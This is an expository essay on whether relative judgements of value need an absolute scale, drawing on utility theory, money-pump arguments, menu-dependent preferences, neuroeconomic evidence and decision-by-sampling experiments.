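# Whether relative judgements of value can be modelled without an absolute scale from good to bad

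## What an absolute scale of value would have to be

A relative judgement of value ranks one thing above another, as when someone choosing a drink says she would rather have beer than tea. Most everyday judgements of value are like this, comparing a few options on one occasion. An absolute scale of value would give each thing its own value, somewhere between bad and good, regardless of what it is compared with. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether relative judgements require such a scale. The drinker may have a value for each drink and prefer beer because its value is higher, or she may only compare the two drinks and have no separate value for either.

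The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, whereas words such as "good" evaluate one item alone. Philosophers have tried to define "good" in terms of "better", and the reverse. Someone can prefer beer to tea while enjoying both or disliking both, so the preference alone does not make either drink good or bad.

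### Ranking, distances and zero

An absolute scale of value can mean any of three things. It can be a single ranking of all the options that holds in every context. It can be a scale with measurable distances, so that it makes sense to ask whether the step from coffee to tea is larger than the step from tea to beer. Or it can be a scale with a zero point that separates good from bad.

A model can have one of these and lack another. The basic economic model of a consumer contains only a ranking. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) points out that a preference relation holds no information about the intensity of anyone's feelings. A teacher who lists her students from best to worst and draws a line between pass and fail has a ranking and a zero, but no distances. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, has distances and a zero,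 but the zero can move. In that theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo, according to the review *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011). Distances also give an order, since the difference between two values shows which is higher, but the distances and the order might hold in only one context and change in the next.

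The terms for distinguishing kinds of scale come from psychology. A committee of the British Association debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members remained about as divided as they were at the start. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measuring means assigning numbers to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. We can tell which kind a scale is by how its numbers can be changed without making them less useful.

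An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals. Any change that keeps the numbers in the same order, such as squaring positive numbers, preserves all the information in an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales of temperature, and a formula of the form *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, converts one to the other. Because the formula can add a constant, the zero is a convention, and it makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero. It can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet, so an object that is twice as long as another in one unit is twice as long in any unit.

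A single ranking is an ordinal scale of value that holds in every context. If the distances between its positions can be measured, it is an interval scale, and if it also has a true zero, it is a ratio scale. Length is an imperfect analogy for value, because lengths can't be negative, while everything bad would have a value below zero.

### One set of preferences, three sets of numbers

Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure it, and advised social scientists to use only the order in which people rank their options. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to use preferences over gambles to work out how far apart options are in utility.

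The textbook chapter *Utilities* explains the procedure. A person who prefers beer to tea and tea to coffee chooses between tea for certain and a lottery whose prizes are beer and coffee, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 40% chance of beer and a 60% chance of coffee, tea lies 40% of the way from coffee to beer. If we choose 5 for coffee and 15 for beer, tea must be 9, because 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9. That weighted average is the lottery's expected utility, and an assignment of numbers that represents her preferences in this way is a utility function.

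The choice of 5 and 15 was arbitrary, however. Here are three utility functions for the same drinker:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 5 | 0 | −20 |
| Tea | 9 | 2 | −14 |
| Beer | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Even chance of coffee or beer | 10 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| (Beer − tea) ÷ (tea − coffee) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Beer ÷ tea | 1.67 | 2.5 | 0.36 |

The second column is half the first, minus 2.5, and the third is 1.5 times the first, minus 27.5. In every column, beer ranks above tea and tea above coffee, the even gamble ranks above tea for certain, and the step from tea to beer is one and a half times the step from coffee to tea. The signs and the ratios between the drinks' values change from column to column. *Expected Utility* (Denti 2015), a short teaching note, proves the general result that two functions represent the same preferences over gambles exactly when one is a positive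 multiple of the other plus a constant.

Squaring the drinker's utilities keeps the drinks in the same order but changes which gambles are worth taking, so it is not a permissible rescaling. The utilities of coffee, tea and beer go from 5, 9 and 15 to 25, 81 and 225. A gamble with a 35% chance of beer and a 65% chance of coffee has an expected utility of 8.5 on the original numbers, which is below the 9 for tea. On the squared numbers it has an expected utility of 95, which is above the 81 for tea. A person guided by the squared numbers would therefore take a gamble that our drinker refuses.

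People can easily reintroduce a fixed zero by accident. The online post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives no ice cream a utility of 0, vanilla 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate is worth 4 and beats a certain vanilla. Adding 4 to both flavours seems to reverse the preference, since half of 12 is 6 and vanilla is now 7, but only because "no ice cream" was left at zero. It has to move up to 4 as well, which makes the gamble worth 8, still more than vanilla.

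Standard utility theory already works without a fixed zero. A negative utility does not mean that an outcome is bad, and comparing two people's utilities does not show which of them wants a beer more. The online essay *Pinpointing Utility* recommends stating a starting point and a unit whenever one quotes a utility, for example "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day". It also describes a prisoner in hell whose options are all dreadful but have utilities of 1, 0.999 and 0. The prisoner can still choose the best of them by the same reasoning he would use to choose lunch.

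That example shows that choosing does not require a zero, but not that there is no boundary between good and bad. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) helps to explain why. Replacing outcomes with others that have the same spacing (death with a piece of bread, say, and heaven with an earthly utopia) is different from renumbering the same outcomes, and the claim that every comparison of gambles stays the same after the replacement is a substantial assumption about value. Expected utility theory implies it for gambles whose expected utility exists. Someone who thinks that death lies below a real zero, and that gambles which cross the zero call for special caution, is therefore rejecting expected utility theory rather than making a mistake in arithmetic.

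The drinks are in the same order in all three columns of the table. The standard theory assumes that this order holds whatever else is available, and the deeper disagreement is about that assumption.

### One order for every menu

A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. The context of a judgement is wider and covers the circumstances in which a person judges, especially which other options are present or remembered. For a single ranking to describe her judgements, they must meet conditions on both how she compares pairs of options and what happens to those comparisons when the menu changes.

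Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real preferences often have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Such gaps may be harmless, since someone who knows she wants the first of five objects doesn't need to rank the other four.

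Transitivity requires a person who ranks A above B, and B above C, to rank A above C as well. The same entry describes an example by the philosopher George Schumm in which this fails. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, while in each comparison the other colours tie. No numbers can represent these preferences, because the first box would need a higher number than the second, the second a higher number than the third, and the third a higher number than the first. Indifference can also fail to be transitive. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar, and so count each cup in a long series as equal to its neighbour, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth.

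The condition on menus is that adding an option must not reverse a choice between two others. One version from economics, Amartya Sen's condition alpha, requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. Another, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, requires that if a person picks A when B is available, she never picks B when A is available. The two are equivalent when she picks exactly one option from each menu and every pair of options is a possible menu.

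*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) illustrates a violation with a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. This is a preference reversal, in which a change of context alone changes which of two options is preferred. No single ranking can put pie above brownies and brownies above pie. Vlaev and colleagues note that a person who has just eaten a cheese sandwich may now want cake, and a fixed scale can accommodate this change because a second sandwich is worth less to her than the first. But a fixed scale rules out a switch from sandwich to cake because somebody has put an apple on the table.

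Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell from the choices alone whether a person who reverses in this way is confused. In his example, quoted in Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices violate condition alpha, but there is nothing odd about them. Bossert and Suzumura show that a single ranking can still account for her choices if we list the options that a norm forbids on each menu and require only that she choose the best of the rest. Taking an apple then always ranks above taking none, but politeness forbids taking the last one.

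In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. According to the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, preferences combine with beliefs to cause choices, and here the person learns something about the house from the longer menu. Tea in a house with cocaine is a different outcome from tea in a house without it, so a single ranking can include both.

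Redescribing options in this way is reasonable when the difference plainly matters to the person. But if "pie when there is crème caramel" can always count as a different option from "pie when there is none", some ranking will fit any behaviour, and we learn nothing about the diner from the fact that one exists. The claim that the diner has a single ranking is informative only if the options are described the same way when the menu changes.

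A ranking of options can depend on the menu even when every outcome has a fixed number. *Utilities* works through the case of a student on the night before an exam, who does not know how hard the exam will be:

| | Very hard exam | Medium exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Study | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Call family | 7 | 8 | 9 |

She follows the minimax regret rule. For each kind of exam, she works out how far each option falls short of the best one available, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 14 for the party, 17 for studying and 11 for the call, so she calls her family. If the host cancels the party, the best result with an easy exam drops from 20 to 9. The largest shortfall is then 6 for studying and 8 for the call, so she studies. Her order of the two remaining options has reversed, even though the values of their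 outcomes and the distances between those values are unchanged.

Dependence on context differs from moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true only relative to the standards of some person or society. Someone who believes in one correct morality can agree that it permits taking an apple from a basket of two but forbids taking the last one. A relativist can believe that each society has a fixed ranking of everything, regardless of context.

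Vlaev and colleagues arrange theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end are value-first theories, in which the brain computes a value for each option independently of the others and favours the highest. (Many economists claim only that people choose *as if* they consulted such values.) In the middle are theories in which context affects the values, or in which attributes such as price and taste have stable values but whole options do not. At the other end are theories in which people only make comparisons and never compute a value. They liken this to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects without showing what either weighs. They add that steady preferences are not evidence against this view, because a person who keeps making her comparisons in the same surroundings will keep getting the same results.

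## The case for one scale behind every judgement

A pan balance gives consistent results because each object has a weight, even if nobody measures it. Defenders of an absolute scale think people's judgements of value are consistent for a similar reason. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure utility, and the theorem behind their method is the mathematical basis for this view. It shows that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

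### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The axioms apply to preferences over gambles, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with only one prize. Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would prefer the orange if the apple were made slightly worse, whereas she still couldn't compare the two.

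Some philosophers think transitivity follows from the meaning of "better" alone. It applies to indifference as well as preference, so it rules out both the coffee drinker's judgements about the long series of cups and the shopper's cycle of judgements about the ornament boxes.

Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This rules out treating an outcome as so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain. For example, someone who prefers a dollar to a penny, and a penny to death, must be willing to take some small risk of death to get the dollar instead of the penny.

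Independence requires that replacing a prize in a gamble with a better one never makes the gamble worse, as Abram Demski explains in an online introduction to the theorem. If our drinker prefers beer to tea, she must also prefer a coin toss between beer and coffee to one between tea and coffee. The axiom concerns chances and not quantities, so she can still prefer tea after three beers. Maurice Allais found in 1953 that people violate independence under some conditions.

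The proof converts every gamble into a chance of the best outcome. Continuity guarantees that some lottery over beer and coffee is exactly as good to our drinker as tea. For her, that lottery gives a 40% chance of beer and a 60% chance of coffee. Independence lets us replace tea with this lottery in any gamble, so a coin toss between tea and coffee is as good to her as a 20% chance of beer and an 80% chance of coffee. We can reduce any gamble over the three drinks in the same way, and she prefers whichever gamble reduces to the larger chance of beer.

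That chance is the gamble's expected utility if we set coffee at 0 and beer at 1. Tea then has a utility of 0.4, and the coin toss has 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. The teaching site EconPort gives the general formula for a gamble *g* with prizes *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

*u*(*g*) = *p*₁*u*(*a*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*a*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*a*ₙ)

The utility function is unique only up to a choice of unit and zero, so the theorem provides a ranking of options and measurable distances between them, but no boundary between good and bad. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a computer-checked proof that a person satisfies the axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility.

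None of this shows that the drinker has these numbers in her head. We found tea's 0.4 by having her compare tea with lotteries over beer and coffee, so the number summarises her comparisons. Daniel Bernoulli had used the same formula in the eighteenth century, but HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted it differently, by starting from preferences over lotteries. We can conclude only that she chooses *as if* she had a utility function and maximised its expected value. A shopper who always buys the highest available item on her doctor's list also has transitive preferences, and she may not have valued anything on the list.

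Paul Samuelson showed in the 1930s that people who choose consistently behave as if they had an internal value for each option and picked the highest. Some neuroeconomists, who study how the brain produces economic choices, make the stronger claim that people choose this way because they really do have such values. Wu and Glimcher (2018) describe how researchers came to propose this in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*. Supporting the claim requires evidence from the brain.

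There is some evidence for a single scale. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) reports on neurons that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad studied in monkeys. The neurons' response to one food did not depend on which other food was available, as if they responded to steak the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster. Padoa-Schioppa explained that preferences will be transitive if values do not change with the menu.

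However, choices can also be transitive when the brain encodes value relative to the menu. Suppose it divides each option's value by the total for the menu. An option worth 6 then gets 0.4 next to an option worth 9, and 0.33 when an option worth 3 joins them. Its encoded value changes, but the order of the options doesn't. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found neurons in another part of the monkey cortex that encode value relative to the available alternatives.

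The theorem is limited in a more basic way, because its axioms concern a single preference order and make no reference to what else is on the menu. The diner who switches from apple pie to brownies when there is crème caramel could satisfy all four axioms both with the caramel on the menu and without it. She would then have two utility functions, and the theorem doesn't imply that they agree. Defenders of a single ranking need some further reason to think that preferences should satisfy the axioms and also stay the same across menus.

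### The money pump

The usual reason for assuming a single scale is that other people could exploit anyone whose preferences go round in a circle. Suppose a diner prefers steak to beer, ice cream to steak, and beer to ice cream. If she starts with a beer, a seller can charge her 5 cents to swap it for a steak, 5 cents to swap the steak for an ice cream, and 5 cents to swap the ice cream for a beer. She then has a beer again but is 15 cents poorer, and twenty rounds would cost her $3.

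This version assumes she treats each swap as her last choice. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that she could look at the whole series of offers first. Gustafsson agrees that the standard version is not very convincing. He thinks a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational person would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew the offers in advance.

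Foresight protects her from the seller's three swaps if he will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can work out that if she had the ice cream, she would pay to swap it for beer. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with a beer and 15 cents poorer, and she would rather keep the steak. So she accepts the first swap and refuses the second, and she has paid 5 cents for a steak she wanted more than her beer.

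Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. In his "Upfront Money Pump", the seller first offers to let her keep the beer for 5 cents and make no more offers. If she declines, he offers an ice cream for the beer at no charge, and if she declines that too, he offers a steak for it at no charge. She works backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result she foresees if she declines | Her choice |
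|---|---|---|---|
| First | Beer, 5 cents poorer | Ice cream | Accept |
| Second | Ice cream | Steak | Accept |
| Third | Steak | Beer | Accept |

She would take the steak at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between ice cream and steak, and she would take the ice cream. The first offer is then a choice between ice cream and a beer that costs her 5 cents. She prefers the beer, so she pays for it, although she could have kept it for nothing by declining all three offers. If a small extra payment never changes her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay any amount. Gustafsson describes one that costs more than $1,000,000.

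Because her choice at the first offer ends the series, the upfront version assumes only that she trusts her own rationality as long as she has made no mistake. Gustafsson also discusses a pump that repeats offers when she turns them down. That pump needs the stronger assumption that she would still trust her rationality after an irrational choice, when she could reasonably doubt it.

She might refuse to pay for any swap, but Gustafsson argues that if she prefers steak to beer, there should be some sum, perhaps a tiny one, that she would pay to have the steak. She might also say that a beer she paid for when she could have kept it for free is different from, and worse than, a beer that simply costs 5 cents. This is like treating "pie when there is crème caramel" as a separate dessert. Gustafsson allows two outcomes to count as different only if a rational person may care about the difference,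 and he denies that she may rationally care about this one.

In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a more careful rule for refusing offers, called self-regulation. Under this rule, the diner avoids, if she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have picked from the full list of possible results. She would never pick "beer, 5 cents poorer" from a list that also contains "beer", so she declines the first offer and keeps her money.

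Gustafsson has a money pump for her too. She starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of beer, ice cream or steak. The seller offers to exchange it for a ticket with the same prizes, each with a 5-cent charge. If she declines, he waits for the draw and then offers to swap her prize, for 10 cents, for the item she prefers to it. She would accept that swap whichever prize she had won, so declining the first offer amounts to taking an equal chance of the same three items with a 10-cent charge. Her original ticket is better than either result, but neither accepting nor declining the first offer would leave her with it. She therefore can't use the rule to choose between them, and she takes the 5-cent charge.

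She could still decide never to complete a money pump and stick to that decision. Gustafsson rejects this strategy because he thinks a choice should depend only on the options she can still reach, not on those she has already passed up. His argument should persuade people who accept that principle, but others think it can be rational to honour an earlier plan, and a diner who does so loses no money. The threat of losing money therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is now about what rationality requires.

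Gustafsson holds that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on the luck of whom she meets, so it doesn't matter that she will probably never meet such a seller. He argues that her payment shows something is wrong with her preferences, but he doesn't claim that paying is a mistake given those preferences.

If the argument succeeds, it supports a ranking. Gustafsson also offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. Measurable distances between values depend on continuity, so the case for them is weaker than the case for a ranking. No money pump can establish a zero point between good and bad, because moving the zero changes none of the choices.

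The argument for completeness also needs an extra assumption. The person who can't compare apples with oranges may swap her apple for an orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple. But her preferences don't require the second swap, and if she stops after the first, she has merely traded an apple for an orange. So Gustafsson defends a rule of caution, under which she should not give up the apple for a later choice between the orange and a worse apple unless she prefers the orange to the worse apple.

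### Can a seller exploit someone by changing the menu?

The dessert eater's preferences contain no cycle within either menu, but her favourite differs between the two, and a waiter can use this to take money from her. Suppose she has brownies, and only pie and brownies are on the table. She pays 5 cents to swap her brownies for pie. The waiter then brings out a crème caramel, and she pays another 5 cents to swap back. She has her brownies again but has lost 10 cents to the waiter, who can return the caramel to the kitchen and repeat the process.

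The seller has to know which dessert reverses the buyer's preference and be able to offer and withdraw it. Glimcher (2022) gives an example of such a reversal. Someone prefers a guaranteed $3 to a 50% chance of $10 when a 50% chance of $3 is also available, but prefers the chance of $10 when that third option is removed. These reversals are systematic and repeatable, so a seller could learn to produce them. The third option is plainly worse than a guaranteed $3, so the seller can offer it with little risk of having to supply it.

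The waiter also needs the caramel to stop affecting her when he removes it. If remembering the caramel affects her as much as seeing it, she will keep her brownies from then on, and he will earn his 10 cents only once.

If she knows what he is planning, she can see that if she pays for pie, she will end up with brownies and 10 cents poorer, so she refuses. But he can use Gustafsson's upfront trick here too. This time she has the pie, and he tells her that he will soon bring out a caramel and offer to swap her pie for brownies, unless she pays 5 cents now to keep the pie for good. She prefers pie to brownies until the caramel arrives, but she foresees that she will swap once it does, so she pays 5 cents for a pie she could have kept for nothing. The trick fails if just hearing about the caramel changes her preference, because she will then decline to pay and be glad to get the brownies.

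It is less clear that this loss shows she is irrational. Gustafsson assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout the offers. He uses this assumption to answer an objection based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players with different preferences reach a result that is worse for both. The diner has different preferences with and without the caramel, so she is more like those two players than like a person whose cyclic preferences stay the same.

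The same question arises for a traveller whom Gustafsson borrows from the philosopher John Broome. The traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. No seller can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", so the usual money pump can't start. Gustafsson replies that the traveller cares about cowardice, not about the list of alternatives. A seller could in principle offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences do form a cycle and the pump works. If he doesn't, a single ranking fits his preferences once we describe the outcomes properly.

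A cycle is hard to separate from a menu effect. The diner compared the steak, the ice cream and the beer two at a time, so her cycle was already spread over three menus. Webb, Glimcher and Louie, in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, point out that if values can depend on the menu in any way, we can construct a series of menus that reveals a cycle. But if the brain only divides each value by the menu's total, the order of the options never changes, so a seller can't exploit the shift in values. The money pump therefore counts only against context effects that reverse preferences, and someone has to control the context to profit from a reversal.

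### Choosing between things from different contexts

Unlike the money pump argument, which is about how people ought to choose, an argument in Paul Glimcher's textbook *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2010) is about how they are able to choose at all. Philippe Tobler and colleagues had suggested in 2005 that the brain encodes only relative values, and Glimcher uses an example to show what would go wrong if the brain stored nothing else.

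Glimcher concluded that, for a person's preferences to be transitive across different sets of options, the brain must represent absolute subjective values somewhere. For example, a person might learn to choose between A, $1,000,000 worth of goods, and B, $100,000 worth, and separately between C, $1,000 worth, and D, $100 worth. If she remembers only whether each item was the better or worse of its pair, she will choose C over B, taking $1,000 worth of goods over $100,000 worth.

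More detailed memories of the same kind would not help her. If she remembers each item's share of the total value of its pair, A and C both have 10/11 and B and D both have 1/11, so C still looks better than B. If she instead remembers the exact differences, B looks even worse, because it fell $900,000 short of A while C beat D by $900. She could have a perfect interval scale for each pair and still choose wrongly, because she would not know how the zero of one scale relates to the zero of the other.

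Glimcher's example proves that someone choosing from memory must carry some information from one context to another to choose correctly, but not that this information must be an absolute value for each item. She might remember choosing B over a fifth item, and that item over C, and infer that B is better than C without knowing how much anything is worth. She might remember that A and B came from a far richer set of prizes than C and D, as people remember that one shop was expensive and another cheap after forgetting every price. Or she might ignore her earlier choices and compare B and C (a sports car and a sofa, say) afresh. Glimcher's chooser goes wrong because she relies on old results from different comparisons.

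Any method that gets every pair right amounts to a single ranking, as a defender of the scale can point out. But as with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this means only that she chooses as if she assigned values, and she may never store a value for anything. The order A, B, C, D is enough to settle all six possible choices between two of the four items. Glimcher also mentions the continuity axiom, and to choose well between gambles she would need to know something about the distances between the items too. Even then, the scale's unit and zero point would be arbitrary.

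The reply is stronger as an argument about economy. A person who stored the result of every comparison would need six records for four items and 4,950 for a hundred. If she stored one value per item instead, she would need only a hundred records for a hundred items, and she could add a new item without comparing it with all the others. It is therefore plausible that people store values for things they often encounter alongside different alternatives, such as foods. This is less plausible for unfamiliar things, which people can compare on the spot without storing anything.

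The argument also assumes that people usually get such choices right. *Transitivity of preferences* re-examined data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive choice and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that there is no unambiguous evidence that individuals violate transitivity. Someone who changes her mind between two sessions can appear to have a cycle when she has had two different rankings. But this doesn't prove that people have one ranking for all contexts, and in some experiments people do make the mistake of Glimcher's chooser.

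Glimcher's account of how the brain encodes value is less absolute than his conclusion suggests. According to an online review, *[REVIEW] Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, the book also reports that the brain encodes value relative to drifting reference points, so nobody can recover the absolute values afterwards. A value on a drifting scale could still carry over from one choice to the next and lead someone to take the $100,000 today, but it would not give the goods a permanent place between bad and good.

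## The case that people compare without measuring

Vlaev and colleagues doubt that people need even a drifting scale. They accept that people have preferences, many of them steady, but question whether people work out values when they choose. An economist can say that someone who picks beer over tea chooses as if each drink had a value, but a psychologist has to explain the mental process behind her choice. Vlaev and colleagues argue that much of the evidence fits theories in which she compares the drinks without working out a value for either, and that these theories are the simplest explanation unless something shows that she also values the drinks.

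### Three kinds of theory

In value-first theories, a person choosing between two drinks values each one separately and picks the one with the higher value. Expected utility theory and prospect theory are both value-first. Prospect theory's reference point can move, but the value of one gamble still doesn't depend on which other gambles are on offer. Value-first theories can also allow for random error, so they are consistent with people occasionally ordering the drink they value less.

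Other theories keep values but let the context affect the choice. In regret theory, a gambler values each outcome and then adjusts that value for the regret she expects to feel if another gamble would have paid more. In decision field theory, people have a scale of value for each attribute, such as price or taste, but not for whole options. The drinker's attention wanders between price and taste, and she keeps a running total of how far one drink is ahead of the other on the attribute she is considering. She chooses a drink when its total lead is large enough.

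Comparison-only theories do without the attribute scales too. One, the priority heuristic, describes how people choose between gambles. They first compare the smallest prizes and, if these differ enough, take the gamble with the larger one. If not, they compare the chances of getting the smallest prize and, if those are also close, the largest prizes. They never combine a prize with its probability, so no gamble gets an overall value. According to another, query theory, people ask themselves a series of questions about an object. Sellers and buyers ask the questions in different orders, so they remember different reasons and name different prices for the same thing.

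### Decision by sampling

Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed a comparison-only theory called decision by sampling in 2006. Suppose the drinker is considering a £5 beer. She remembers another price and checks whether £5 is lower, but not by how much. If it is lower, the beer gets a point. She repeats this with other remembered prices and with other attributes, such as taste, and does the same for the other drinks on offer. She picks the first drink to reach a certain number of points.

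The score of a price is therefore the share of remembered prices that are higher. If the drinker has spent the week at a festival, she may remember beers at £6, £6.50, £7, £7.50 and £8. A price of £5 is lower than all five, so it scores 1. If she has spent the week in a cheap pub, she may remember £3, £3.50, £4.20, £4.60 and £6. The same £5 is now lower than only one of them, so it scores 0.2.

This alone can't make her prefer a dear beer to an identical cheap one, because £4 beats every price that £5 beats. A preference reversal requires a second attribute. Suppose there is also a £4 beer, which tastes better than two of the five beers she remembers, while the £5 beer tastes better than three of them. If she considers price and taste equally often, the average of the two shares is the chance that a comparison earns the beer a point:

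| Remembered prices | Beer | Share beaten on price | Share beaten on taste | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | £4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Festival | £5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cheap pub | £4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cheap pub | £5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A drinker will usually choose the £5 beer after seeing festival prices and the £4 beer after seeing pub prices. Neither the beers nor her taste has changed, but £4 and £5 rank the same among the festival prices.

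The theory also explains why an extra £100 seems to matter less to people who already have more. Economists usually attribute this to a utility function that flattens out as wealth increases. In decision by sampling, it happens because people come across small sums more often than large ones. Suppose someone remembers payments of £20, £40, £60, £110, £130, £150, £180, £300, £600 and £950. A prize of £100 is larger than three of the ten and a prize of £200 is larger than seven, so the extra £100 raises the prize's relative rank by 0.4. Going from £900 to £1,000 raises it by only 0.1.

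If the sums of money a person remembers never changed, any given sum would always be larger than the same share of them, and we could use those shares as a utility function. So an experimenter can tell decision by sampling apart from a value-first theory only by changing what people compare things with.

### Loudness, gambles and pain

Psychologists first ran experiments of this kind on sensation. *Inconsistency in risk preferences* (Vlaev, 2011) describes one from 1954, in which W. R. Garner asked people to pick a tone half as loud as another. One group chose from mostly quiet tones and another from mostly loud ones, and both sets included the tone that was half as loud. Each group picked a tone from the middle of its own set, so the first group's "half as loud" was much quieter than the second's.

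People are much better at saying which of two tones is louder than at saying how loud a single tone is. Vlaev and colleagues report that people can reliably distinguish about 100 levels of loudness by comparing tones. A researcher can use these judgements to build a scale that reliably predicts which of two tones people will call louder. People could therefore rank tones consistently without any sense of how loud each one is.

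Context can also change what people like. When most of the drinks in an experiment contained little sugar, people judged a given drink to be sweeter than when most contained a lot. They also found a lower amount of sugar most pleasant. This is harder to reconcile with a single ranking than Garner's result, because the drink people liked best changed with the other drinks in the series.

Gambles show a similar effect. In 2003, Stewart, Chater and colleagues asked people what a 50% chance of £200 was worth. The most popular answer was £60 when the options were £40, £50, £60 and £70, but £100 when they were £90, £100, £110 and £120. This can't be explained by some people's preferred answer being missing from the list. Someone who thought the gamble was worth £100 should have picked £70 from the first list, and someone who thought it was worth £60 should have picked £90 from the second. People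 may have taken the list as a hint about sensible answers, as Sen's guest learned something about the house from the offer of cocaine, but someone with a firm value for the gamble would not need the hint.

*The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues, 2009) used real money and electric shocks instead of hypothetical answers. In each round, participants received one shock and then offered part of their money for that round, either 40p or 80p, to avoid fifteen more. They offered markedly more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were weak than when they were strong. The effect of context was about 50% in a chart of demand for relief from the medium shock. Offers were also about twice as high when people had 80p as when they had 40p.

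These offers imply a preference reversal. Suppose someone would pay up to 30p for relief when the other shocks are weak but only 20p when they are strong. If relief costs 25p, she buys it in the first case but not in the second. No single ranking of combinations of money and pain fits both choices.

However, a medium shock might really hurt more after a series of weak ones. In that case her feelings would have changed, but she might still be valuing the same feeling in the same way each time. This doesn't explain the effect of the money, since an extra 40p shouldn't make a shock hurt more. Part of that effect could come from the limit on offers, because someone with 40p can't offer 50p. But small changes in the money for one round hardly affect anyone's total wealth, so a person with a stable trade-off between money and pain should have made much the same offers wherever the limit allowed.

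The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer is more favourable to pricing pain. In AlphaGalileo's *How much does it hurt?*, he argues that money gives people a shared scale for pain and measures it more precisely than ratings from one to ten. He recommends this method for clinical trials, which assign patients to groups at random. The two views are compatible, because a trial can compare the prices two groups name in the same circumstances, even if both would name different prices elsewhere.

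### Learning in one set and choosing in another

In all these experiments, people judged what was in front of them. Glimcher's thought experiment about the $100,000 and the $1,000 instead concerned people who learn values in one context and use them in another, and psychologists have since run real versions of it. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes a 2015 version by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. Participants learned about two options that sometimes gave a reward and two that sometimes imposed a penalty. One option in each pair was better, and after choosing, participants could see what the other would have given them.

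Palminteri and colleagues then offered the worse of the two rewarding options against the better of the two punishing ones. Participants tended to choose the punishing option. They had learned to choose it over something worse, and had learned to avoid the rewarding option in favour of something better. They misjudged the zero point as well as the ranking, because they chose an option that could only bring losses over one that could only bring gains.

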